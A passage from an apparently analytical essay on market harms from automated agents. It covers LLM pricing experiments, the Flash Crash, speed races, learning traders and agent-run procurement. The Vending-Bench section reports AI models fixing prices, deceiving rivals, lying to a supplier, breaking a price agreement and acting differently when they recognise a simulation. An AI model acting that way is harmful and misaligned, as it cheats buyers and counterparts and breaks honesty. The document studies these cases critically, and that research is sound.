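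Firms increasingly let software rewrite an agent's instructions until the agent performs better. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) tested what this does in a simulated market with two sellers. After each round of trading, a language model read both sellers' records and revised a page of general advice that both received in the next round. Tian forbade the model from using the advice to pass secret information between the sellers.

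After three rounds, each seller's profit was closer to its monopoly level (*p* = 0.03), and prices were steadier. The advice now recommended keeping relative discounts stable and avoiding exact ties. Sellers behaved similarly in new markets with different demand. But the sellers' combined profit did not rise significantly, so optimisation seems mainly to have made profits steadier and more evenly divided. There is little sign that it increased the total cost to buyers.

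In Tian's experiment, one optimiser wrote the advice for both sellers, much as one software company might serve two competing shops. Hadfield and Koh worry that this arrangement could lead to backdoor collusion. Two shops that optimised their prompts separately might each learn to undercut the other instead, but the experiment doesn't show whether they would.

### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, gives agents much more freedom in its Vending-Bench simulation. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It chooses stock, negotiates with suppliers and sets prices, and is instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location.

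Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench simulation in early 2026. Andon Labs, quoted in Inc., also found that the model deceived other players and took advantage of one in difficulty. Opus 4.8 behaved better, though not clearly on principle. In reasoning that Andon Labs published in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, the model rejected collusion as risky and "probably against the rules". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains from collusion.

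Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that some of the earlier conduct returned with the next model, Claude Fable 5. In an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose fixing prices. In separate business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

In July 2026, Andon Labs ran a simulated vending competition between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes how the models began to coordinate prices once they learned that their machines would compete on the same street. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, quoting TechCrunch).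 Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

These accounts include both honest and dishonest conduct. The two can mostly be distinguished by checking, as proposed earlier, whether an action would still be profitable if it left nobody with a false belief.

| Conduct | Example | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|
| Open price coordination | Opus 4.6's cartel; Fable 5's proposals to fix prices | No |
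| Pressure on a dependent rival | Fable 5's plan to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer and dictate its prices | No, if it honours the terms of supply |
| Broken agreement | Sol's price of 2.14 after proposing a floor of 2.15 | Yes, if it never meant to keep the floor |
| Lie | Fable 5's claim to a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted less | Yes |

A cartel is usually secret, but it doesn't depend on deceiving buyers. If the sellers running all the drink machines on a street agree to charge 2.15, a buyer who knows about the agreement still has to pay 2.15. Secrecy mainly protects the sellers from the authorities, because competition law forbids agreeing on a price floor.

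Only the price coordination and the pressure on a dependent rival are directly relevant to harm by honest agents. The evidence for the pressure is weaker, because Fable 5's plan shows only what the model was considering. If such a plan worked, the harm would come from ending competition between the two machines, and it could happen even if every invoice were accurate.

Sol's broken promise was the most dishonest part of the July contest, but it was better for buyers than keeping the promise, because a model that always kept its word would have been a more reliable cartel member. Buyers saved a cent per bottle at first, and further undercutting would have saved them more.

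### Objections to the evidence

Models often recognise that they are in a simulation. Andon Labs noticed that a model may then excuse bad conduct because no real person is affected, or avoid it because the simulation might contain a penalty. A related problem is that the simple pricing games use a market from a well-known paper. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that published work on antitrust already influences how models set prices. If so, some of the coordination could come from imitating the literature, but models would bring the same habits to a real shop.

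A second complaint is that the instructions reward only winning. This is a fair criticism of Vending-Bench, since few owners would tell an employee to do whatever it takes. It weakens any estimate of how often such conduct would occur in business, but not the narrower claim that an agent can harm buyers when its objective leaves them out, which is the condition being tested. The instructions in the pricing experiments are fairly ordinary. Adding a rule against collusion may not be enough. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did.

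The Vending-Bench comparisons also rest on few runs. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least as wide as 9 of 12 runs against 4 of 12, in either direction, would appear about one time in ten. Individual episodes such as Sol's price cut show that a behaviour is possible but provide almost no evidence of how common it is. The pricing experiments are stronger evidence, with about 20 runs per condition, and they all show that some widely used models keep prices well above the competitive level.

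Undercutting can destroy cartels, which is the strongest objection to concerns about price coordination, but buyers can't count on it. Sol broke its agreement at once, and half of Lee's DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts, while 19 of 20 Claude markets settled on stable prices without messages or an agreement to break. Undercutting might be more common outside the laboratory, because no new seller could enter the markets that Lee and Fish and colleagues simulated. A real newcomer would have good reason to look for rivals that respond to only one undercut in five.

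## Crashes, speed races and uninformative prices in automated trading

Besides raising prices, faithful agents can harm a market by making prices swing for no good reason, wasting money competing with one another, or making prices a poorer guide to what traders know. Even two one-line pricing rules can send a price out of control.

### Two rules and a book about flies

In April 2011, two shops on Amazon each listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for more than $1.7 million. Used copies started at $35.54. Michael Eisen, a biologist whose lab wanted a copy, followed the prices until he understood them and described what he found in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which the AI Incident Database reproduces.

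Once a day, a shop called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, which some hours later set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268, so they rose nearly elevenfold in ten rounds. At that rate, a price of $135 takes about 51 days to reach $23.7 million, the peak that bordeebook's price hit on 18 April. The next day profnath's price had fallen to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's soon dropped to $134.97.

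Each rule makes some sense on its own. The first shop apparently wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Eisen guesses that the second, bordeebook, didn't own the book and planned to buy its rival's copy if a customer ordered one, so it needed a mark-up. If the rival's price had been fixed at $40, bordeebook's rule would have produced a steady price of $50.82. Prices rise without limit only if the two shops' multipliers multiply to more than 1, and neither shopkeeper could have discovered this by checking only her own rule.

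The harm was small. For a while, nobody could buy a new copy at a reasonable price, but 15 used copies were for sale. Both shops lost any chance of a sale, so they had every reason to correct their pricing rules once they noticed the prices.

### The Flash Crash

A similar loop, with much more money at stake, involved a program that responded to trading volume. In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly.

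Two regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Their joint report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, begins its description of the crash with one large order in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes that description at length and adds an analysis of trading records that identify every account.

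At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no minimum price or time limit. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the company could instead have sold the contracts as a single block or had a person manage the sale. A sale of this size would usually take about five hours, according to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, but this one took 20 minutes.

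Following volume is normally sensible because heavy trading usually means that the market has plenty of *liquidity*, so a trader can sell a lot without moving the price much. That afternoon, much of the volume came from *high-frequency traders*, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding anything for long. The 16 busiest such accounts together rarely held more than 4,000 contracts, so when they bought from the program, they soon had to sell, often to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the regulators compared this to passing a hot potato. Each of these trades counted as volume, and higher volume made the program sell faster.

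The strength of this loop depends on how many times each contract the program sells changes hands before an investor keeps it. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons. If each contract the program sells changes hands only once, the program's sales settle at about 990 a minute. They settle at about 1,640 a minute if each contract changes hands five times, and at 9,000 if each changes hands ten times. Above about 11 times (1 divided by the program's 9% share of trading volume), sales grow without limit.

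By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, an average of 2,600 a minute, and the E-mini had fallen 5.1%. Offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many came from ordinary savers' *stop-loss orders*, which tell a broker to sell if the price falls below a set level. Like the fund's program, these orders could add to a fall by responding to it exactly as instructed.

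### How much did one order matter?

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, replied that the order was a small share of trading and that more than half of it went through while prices were rising. The published figures support both points. The 75,000 contracts were about 1.5% of the 5.1 million traded that day. After the pause, the price rose even as the program sold its last 40,000 contracts. If the whole sale took 20 minutes, the program sold those contracts in six or seven minutes, more than twice as fast as before the pause.

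Others were also selling heavily. Kirilenko and colleagues found that investors reducing their holdings, including the fund, frequently sold more than 5,000 contracts a minute during the fall and 10,000 to 20,000 a minute around its lowest point. *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), concluded that there was "no one culprit" and noted that bad economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day. Prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing fake orders in the same market that day, so some of the selling pressure that others saw may not have been real.

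Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders, whom many people blamed for the crash, didn't cause it but made it worse. While prices fell, these firms adjusted their holdings in much the same way as on the three previous days. Their usual behaviour includes taking the last few offers at a price before slower traders can, just before the price moves. This speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds on a calm day, but when prices are already falling fast, it uses up buy orders that other sellers need.

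The fund's order was therefore probably a trigger, and its effect depended on how few buyers were left. But the fund still instructed its program badly. It wanted a reasonable price but left price out of the instruction, so the program kept selling as buyers disappeared. A price limit would have narrowed this private gap. There was also a social gap, because the fund's calculations didn't include other investors' losses in the crash.

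Kirilenko and colleagues think that brief crashes like this probably do little harm to how markets allocate money and risk, although they shake some people's confidence. Much of what savers lost by selling at absurd prices went to the buyers.

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because its trading system failed to do what its owners had specified. Knight had installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still ran old code, which kept sending orders after it had filled customers' requests, and the firm made millions of unwanted trades. Comparing the system's behaviour with its specification would have revealed the fault, whereas the same check on the fund's program would have found nothing wrong.

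### Racing for speed

High-frequency traders also spend heavily to be faster than one another. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) give the best-known explanation of why this is wasteful. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026), a survey of market design, includes their argument.

Suppose a *market maker*, a firm that offers both to buy and to sell a share, is offering to sell at 100.01. The price of a related futures contract jumps, and everyone can see that the share is now worth 100.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, while nine other firms send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so if all ten firms are equally fast, the cancellation arrives first only one time in ten. Otherwise the market maker loses 0.04 per share, even though it learned the news as soon as anyone else.

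Traders call these very fast purchases *sniping*. The market maker's expected loss from each instance of sniping is 0.036 per share, and it covers these losses by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices. If sniping happens once for every 20 shares that ordinary investors trade with the market maker, those investors pay an extra 0.0018 per share.

Being slightly faster than the other firms is therefore valuable both to snipers and to market makers. Suppose two firms each earn 10 when both are slow. Faster equipment costs 3, and a firm that is alone in having it takes 8 from the other. Each firm's profit is then:

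| | Rival stays slow | Rival buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays slow | 10 | 2 |
| Firm buys speed | 15 | 7 |

Buying speed is profitable whatever the rival does, but when both firms buy it, each earns 7 instead of the 10 it would earn if neither did. The 6 they spend in total on cables and computers is a real cost rather than a transfer. In return, prices adjust to public news a few millionths of a second sooner, which hardly helps anyone deciding whether to build a factory or save for a pension. No firm has to deceive anyone, and each firm's program does exactly what its owner wants.

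Ordinary trading data record only completed trades, so they show who won a race but not who else took part. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which also include failed attempts to buy or cancel. They found about one race per minute for each large company's shares. Races typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. The average race was worth only about half of the smallest possible price change, but they estimated that eliminating races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. They also estimated that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide.

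That last figure is extrapolated from one exchange, and it measures what firms win in speed races, not what they waste on speed. The two amounts would be similar if firms spent nearly all of their expected winnings on speed, as the theory predicts. If a few firms have a lasting advantage, they keep more of the winnings as profit and spend less of them on equipment.

### The case for fast traders

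Fast traders have also improved markets. By the late 2000s, they had replaced people as market makers on most exchanges, and estimates cited by the SEC (2014) typically put their share of American equity trading above 50%. Aldridge describes the early evidence on their effects as largely favourable. Hendershott and colleagues (2011) found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Brogaard and colleagues (2014) found that high-frequency traders tended to buy before lasting price rises and to trade against temporary pricing errors. Both habits make prices more informative.

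This evidence is consistent with the findings on races. Fast programs can cost investors much less than human dealers do, but still more than they would under better trading rules. The benefits come mainly from automating the work of a market maker, which doesn't require a firm to be a millionth of a second faster than its rivals.

### Batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose *frequent batch auctions*, in which the exchange collects the orders that arrive within a short interval and trades them together at a single price. In the earlier example, the market maker would usually have time to cancel before the next auction. If it didn't, the nine snipers would have to outbid one another, which would push the price towards 100.05 and eliminate most of the market maker's loss. An exchange can also reduce the advantage of speed without batching. IEX, an American exchange, delays every incoming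 order by 350 millionths of a second.

Aldridge's main objection to batch auctions is that no new price can form between them, so news that arrives just after one auction isn't reflected in the price until the next. Du and Zhu (2017) show in a model that when news arrives at random, the best trading frequency is much higher than the frequency of news. In Aldridge's simulations, total welfare is 52% higher on an ordinary exchange with a visible order book than in batch auctions, partly because even the most impatient traders have to wait half an interval on average.

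Taiwan provides the best real-world test. Its stock exchange used batch auctions for many years, shortened the interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, and switched to continuous trading in 2020. Aldridge cites a different Lee and colleagues (2026), who found that the switch made shares in small and medium-sized companies easier to trade and their prices more efficient, but made large companies' share prices only marginally more efficient. Faster traders captured more of the benefit, and individual investors in smaller companies' shares lost more.

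The Taiwanese results are a good argument against waiting several seconds between auctions, but they are weaker evidence about much shorter intervals. Races last millionths of a second, so even auctions a tenth of a second apart would remove most of the advantage of speed, and the average wait would be only a twentieth of a second.

The European Securities and Markets Authority found in 2019 that 99.9% of orders in the periodic auctions it reviewed took their price from elsewhere, so these auctions were not discovering prices. Traders could copy prices from continuous markets running at the same time. If every exchange used batch auctions, traders would have no continuous price to copy and would have to choose their own.

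### Traders that learn to hold back

Fast traders usually make prices more informative because they act on what they know. Learning programs may discover that acting on it less aggressively is more profitable. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, study this in a simulated market where each asset lasts for one period and then pays out its true value. Short-lived options are a real example. There are four kinds of participant:

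- *Speculators* know the payout in advance.
- *Noise traders* buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, so their orders are random.
- *Information-insensitive investors* ignore news, buying when the price is below the asset's usual value and selling when it is above.
- A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who sent which, and sets the price.

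Suppose an asset is usually worth 100, two speculators learn that this one will pay 106, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. Ignoring noise traders, the outcomes are:

| Speculators' behaviour | Each buys | Price | Profit each | Distance from true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 2 | 104 | 4 | 2 |
| Acting as a cartel | 1.5 | 103 | 4.5 | 3 |

Each speculator would gain by buying more than the cartel amount. If one buys 2.25 while the other still buys 1.5, the first earns 5.06 and the second 3.38. So the cartel outcome wouldn't hold if they traded only once.

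The speculators' extra profit is a transfer from the people they trade with. The fall in *price informativeness*, shown in the last column, harms the market as a whole because other people use the price to make decisions. Price informativeness is how closely a market price reflects what traders know about an asset's value. Dou and colleagues measure it as the variance of the speculators' total orders divided by the variance of the noise traders' orders. In this example, the cartel's orders are three-quarters as large, so the measure falls by 44%.

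Dou and colleagues then replaced the speculators with independent programs that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the retail pricing experiments. Each program received the current asset's true value and the previous asset's price and true value, but not the other programs' orders, and it couldn't send messages. Across a wide range of settings, the programs earned profits above the competitive level, in two ways.

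One way resembles how retail programs punish price cuts. In the example, a price of 103 for an asset worth 106 suggests that both speculators held back, while a price of 104 suggests that at least one didn't. The programs learn to hold back after a moderate price movement and to trade aggressively after a large one. The aggressive trading works as a punishment because it reduces everyone's profit for a while.

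The programs learn this behavior without knowing that they have rivals. Early on, when all of them are trying orders at random, large orders look best. Once every program places large orders, prices move a lot and the estimated value of those orders falls. Through occasional experiments, the programs then find that smaller orders earn more after moderate price movements. When they all switch to smaller orders in those conditions, price movements stay moderate and the conditions recur. After a large movement, aggressive trading still looks best, so the programs return to it, which acts as the punishment.

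The threat works only if the price reveals what the other speculators did. If noise traders place many orders, a price of 104 could easily be due to chance. The same problem arises if there are few information-insensitive investors. The market maker then concentrates on inferring the asset's value from the orders, so speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and the price is a poor indicator of whether any of them stopped cooperating. When the threat does work, it makes the prices it relies on less informative.

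The programs can also trade too cautiously because of a bias in how they learn. Suppose a large order earns 4 on average, but random orders from others make individual results range from −50 to 58. After a bad result, the program assigns large orders a low value and stops placing them, so it gets no new results to correct the estimate. After a good result, it keeps placing large orders until further results bring the estimate back down. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, and they are worst for large orders because those have the most variable results. If all the programs make this mistake, each trades more cautiously than is best for it individually, but they earn more as a group.

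In Dou and colleagues' simulations, higher excess profits went with less liquidity, less informative prices and larger pricing errors, whether the programs reached those profits through threats or through a learning bias. Having more speculators reduces the problem in both cases. Less noise makes threats easier to sustain but weakens the learning bias, so a regulator who made trading less noisy might only replace one cause of the harm with the other.

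Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that it makes no sense to call this collusion when the programs have no agreement, communication or intent. The word does suggest a secret deal, and Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the learning bias might not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' stricter usage. But this dispute is about wrongdoing, and a price that stops at 103 instead of 104 misleads a farmer or an investor just as much if no one is to blame.

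### When both sides gain on paper

Speculators in that model profit from keeping prices close to their usual level. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) shows how scoring agents differently can push prices steadily away from that level. Its model has two agents, a market maker and a trader. Each agent's score is its cash plus its holdings valued at the latest market price, a standard way to measure a portfolio.

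Suppose the trader and the market maker each hold 50 shares and the price is 10. The trader buys one more share from the market maker at 11, and 11 becomes the market price. The trader now has 51 shares worth 561 and has paid 11, so its score is up by 50. The market maker has 49 shares worth 539 and has received 11, so its score is also up by 50. Nothing about the company has changed, but the two scores have risen by 100 in total.

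Foscari and colleagues prove that agents using a common learning method, which gradually adjusts their behaviour towards higher scores, reach a pattern of trading in which the price keeps rising relative to what news alone would justify. The agents don't need to communicate for this to happen. The result holds both for agents that optimise only for the next period and for agents that maximise long-run wealth.

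Here the score is misspecified for the agents' owners too, because the gains disappear when they try to sell. Overpricing also misleads everyone else. In Foscari and colleagues' example, farmers who see the price of wheat rise for no real reason may plant too much of it. The model rules out *short selling*, in which a trader sells borrowed shares to profit from a fall, on the grounds that such positions cancel out across the market. In practice, short sellers can bring an inflated price down, though they may lose a lot of money first if it keeps rising.

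### Planning traders and manipulation

A Q-learning program repeats actions that were profitable before. A planning agent works out the later effects of an action before taking it, including how other traders will respond. Planning could matter most where some traders respond predictably, as *positive-feedback investors* do. These investors, also called trend followers, buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research by Dou and Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate them.

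Speculators might profit by pushing up a price to attract trend followers, then selling. Suppose a share is worth 100 and trades at that price. Two speculators buy enough to push the price to 102, at an average cost of 101. Trend followers then buy, which takes the price to 106. The speculators sell as the price falls back, at an average of 104, and make 3 per share. The trend followers are left with shares that cost them more than 100. For a while, the price also reflects only the speculators' plan, so anyone who uses it to judge the share's value is misled.

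It is unclear whether this is manipulation. Unlike a trader who places fake orders, the speculators really buy the shares and lose money if nobody follows them. The earlier test was whether a strategy would still be profitable if it left nobody with a false belief. A person who buys because she thinks the rise reflects good news would stop if she knew the truth, so profiting from her depends on deception. A fund whose program buys after every 2% rise has no belief about the cause, and telling it the truth would change nothing. By this test, the same purchases could deceive one trend follower but not another.

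Another way to distinguish manipulation from other trading is by intent, which is easier to judge when an agent plans. If an agent recorded that it was buying shares to make others buy, its purpose is fairly clear, whereas a Q-learning program stores only a table of numbers. It therefore seems right to call the planned scheme manipulation, at least when the speculators buy only to set off the trend.

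Trading less aggressively on private information is harder to condemn, because traders have no general duty to trade as much as they profitably could. Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets* also calls this manipulation, while saying that the AI does not intend to collude. Dou and colleagues point out that existing competition enforcement looks for communication or evidence of shared intent, and these programs provide neither.

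### What real markets have shown

The bookseller spiral, the Flash Crash and the speed races happened in real markets, but the evidence that learning traders hold back together, or drift into overpricing, comes from theory and simulation. Such programs are beginning to trade in real markets, though. Dou and colleagues mention that the SEC recently approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning.

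Learning time is again a serious obstacle. Dou and colleagues' programs needed between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, and each period requires a new asset whose true value becomes known at the end. At one period per second, the quickest runs would take nearly eight months of nonstop trading and the slowest about 1,600 years. Hedge funds often avoid this wait by first training such programs in simulated markets. But the retail programs described earlier lost most of their coordination when paired with partners they hadn't trained with, and the same could happen to trading programs. The learning bias might carry over better, since it doesn't depend on recognising a partner's behaviour.

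Researchers also disagree about how many traders there can be before such coordination breaks down. Cartea and colleagues (2022) found that simple learning programs reached uncompetitive prices only if they used the same algorithm and started at the same time, and that prices became competitive with about five or more programs. They concluded that regulators needn't worry. Pastushkov (2024), in *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents*, simulated 100 traders on a central exchange and found that uncompetitive prices could still arise frequently.

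Pastushkov's results also show that holding back doesn't always make prices less accurate. His traders could choose whether to pay for information. When they took account of their own effect on the price, prices were less accurate than in a fully competitive market if information was cheap, but could be more accurate if it was expensive. A plausible reason is that traders won't pay for research if competition immediately removes the profit from it.

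Real trading data may not settle the matter soon. If a price moves only halfway towards an asset's true value, the speculators may have deliberately limited their trading, or they may have known less than the researcher assumes. A simulation avoids this ambiguity because the researcher decides what the speculators know.

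## Procurement and bargaining by agents

In procurement, a firm buys goods or services, such as shopping carts or cleaning, from a particular supplier. The two sides have to agree on delivery, quality and the payment date as well as price and quantity, which are nearly all an agent on a stock exchange has to settle. The extra terms give the two sides more ways to help each other, but they also give a purchasing agent more ways to raise its own score at the supplier's expense.

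Negotiation researchers distinguish *creating value*, which enlarges the surplus, from *claiming value*, which takes a larger share of it. A score that counts only the buyer's savings treats both the same and can even reward a deal that shrinks the surplus.

### The cost of paying later

Suppose a retailer buys $1 million of goods a year from a small manufacturer and pays 60 days after delivery. The retailer's agent, which is scored only on savings, persuades the manufacturer to wait another 60 days. The manufacturer is then owed an extra $1,000,000 × 60 ÷ 365 = $164,384 at any given time. It borrows that amount at 12%, which costs $19,726 a year. Because the retailer pays later, it borrows $164,384 less at 4%, which saves it $6,575 a year. The agent's score rises by $6,575, but the two firms together lose $13,151 a year.

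Two other deals would have raised the score by the same amount:

| Deal | Retailer's saving | Manufacturer's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 60 days later | 6,575 | −19,726 | −13,151 |
| Cut the price by $6,575 | 6,575 | −6,575 | 0 |
| Pay on delivery and cut the price by $13,150 | 6,575 | 6,576 | 13,151 |

The agent has no reason to prefer the last deal, and it will choose the first if that is the easiest to get.

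The loss to the market may be smaller than the loss to the two firms, because some of the interest the manufacturer pays may be profit for its bank, which is a transfer. The rest pays for the work of lending to a small firm, such as checking its accounts.

The manufacturer could raise its price by about 2% to cover its extra interest, and the retailer would then bear the whole loss. Even if the manufacturer passes on only a third of its cost, the retailer gains nothing from paying later. A manufacturer with many customers will probably ask for a higher price when the contract is renewed. One that depends on a single retailer, or competes with firms that borrow cheaply, may have to absorb the cost, and might then spend less on materials or stop supplying the retailer. If the agent is scored on the day the contract is signed, its score won't include any of these effects.

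An agent scored on savings could still reach the better deal if it knew the manufacturer's borrowing rate. It could offer to pay on delivery and demand a discount of almost $19,726, which would save the retailer about $13,000. But a supplier has good reason to hide how badly it needs cash, and private information can prevent worthwhile trades. Some firms may also give an agent a target for payment dates alone, so it couldn't offer earlier payment in return for a discount.

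### Walmart's automated negotiations

Walmart negotiates with suppliers through software from a company called Pactum, according to Fortune (2021). The software began with contracts that people had mostly neglected. Large retailers have thousands of small contracts that their buyers have no time to revisit, according to Retail Dive.

The main account of Walmart's pilot of a negotiating chatbot is a 2022 *Harvard Business Review* article by Van Hoek, DeWitt, Lacity and others. DeWitt was a Walmart executive, so the figures come at least partly from the company. ProcureCon Supply Chain, a trade conference, summarises them. Walmart invited about 100 small suppliers of goods and services for its own use, such as shopping carts and fleet services. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending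 it negotiated. In this summary, it also extended its payment terms by an average of 35 days, but the original figure may have meant an extension *to* 35 days, which would be a smaller change.

Packative, a packaging company, puts the number of suppliers in Walmart's pilot at 89. It reports that Walmart later expanded the program to more than 2,000 suppliers in the United States, Chile and South Africa, with 68% agreeing and average savings of about 3%. These later figures are only a rough guide because they are second-hand and come from a company blog.

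If the 35 days were a true extension and the borrowing rates were those of the retailer and manufacturer above, an average settlement in the pilot would cost a supplier 2.65% of its sales to Walmart (the 1.5% discount plus 1.15% in interest). Walmart would gain 1.88%, and the remaining 0.77% would go to neither. The real borrowing rates may be closer together, and the savings figures don't include anything that suppliers received in return. A 64% agreement rate shows that most suppliers preferred signing to refusing, but a small supplier may sign a poor contract because it fears losing a large customer.

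Use has spread since then. MIT Sloan (2026) names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as companies that use agents for supplier deals at scale. According to *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, Walmart negotiates the restocking of some low-margin goods without human approval, while at Maersk a person approves each final agreement. Procurement Magazine (2026) reported in July that Walmart was using Pactum at scale for payment terms and price discounts.

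This coverage confirms that firms find the software useful, but it doesn't independently measure savings. A teaching case from the Thunderbird School of Global Management on Walmart and Maersk mentions both savings and difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships. The published results don't include how many suppliers later left, whether the quality of their goods changed, or whether they raised prices at renewal. The closest evidence is the MIT centre's remark, made without numbers, that Vodafone saved money while keeping its service quality high.

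According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, suppliers without a current contract often suspect that a buyer is running an automated negotiation only to press its existing supplier on price. If they stop bidding, the buyer loses the competition that kept prices down. Suppliers who decline may also be asked again. Pactum's product page *Capture savings* advertises that a buyer can reopen negotiations in one click with every supplier who declined. Asking again takes the buyer almost no effort, but each request takes up a small supplier's time.

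*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 language models each run an online business for a simulated year, buying from simulated suppliers with different bargaining styles. The suppliers who conceded least made up 48 of the 424 honest suppliers, or 11%, but received only 4.8% of the money that the models spent with honest suppliers. Only 73 of 12,060 negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal, so the models seem to have taken their orders elsewhere rather than failed to agree. If agents favour suppliers who make concessions, suppliers have a reason to start from a higher price.

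### A market with stronger and weaker agents

Walmart's suppliers all faced the same software, so its figures can't show how much the quality of an agent matters. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the agent. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let agents trade their belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system, and nobody could intervene.

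Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets led to real exchanges, and participants didn't know which one until they had completed a survey. Agents in that market struck 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

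For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference is roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic warns that the estimates could be too high if Opus agents were also better at picking good opportunities.

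These price differences are transfers between buyers and sellers. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, which could mean that Haiku agents missed worthwhile trades or that Opus agents got to them first. The four markets produced 782 deals. The real one had 186 and the three unofficial ones averaged about 199, so there is little sign that weaker agents reduced trade.

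People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being fair. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average near 4, so the similar ratings are weaker evidence of fairness than they appear. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps people cared more about which items they got than about a difference of two or three dollars.

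Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect in Anthropic's experiment. Aggressive sellers were no more likely to sell an item. They got about $6 more for what they sold, but they had started with higher asking prices, and the difference mostly disappeared once Anthropic adjusted for that. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more, which is well within chance. With only 69 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The participants were also colleagues selling each other items such as ping-pong balls, so the market was not very adversarial.

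### What a score selects

Instructions mattered much more in a competition where they were the only difference between agents. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent negotiated with every other, for about 120,000 negotiations in all. The results below are from this first version of the study; the final version covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan.

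In one scenario, the agents haggled over the price of a chair, so one side's gain was the other's loss. In another, a landlord bargained with a tenant, and in the third, a recruiter bargained with a job candidate. These last two negotiations covered several issues, and both sides could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them.

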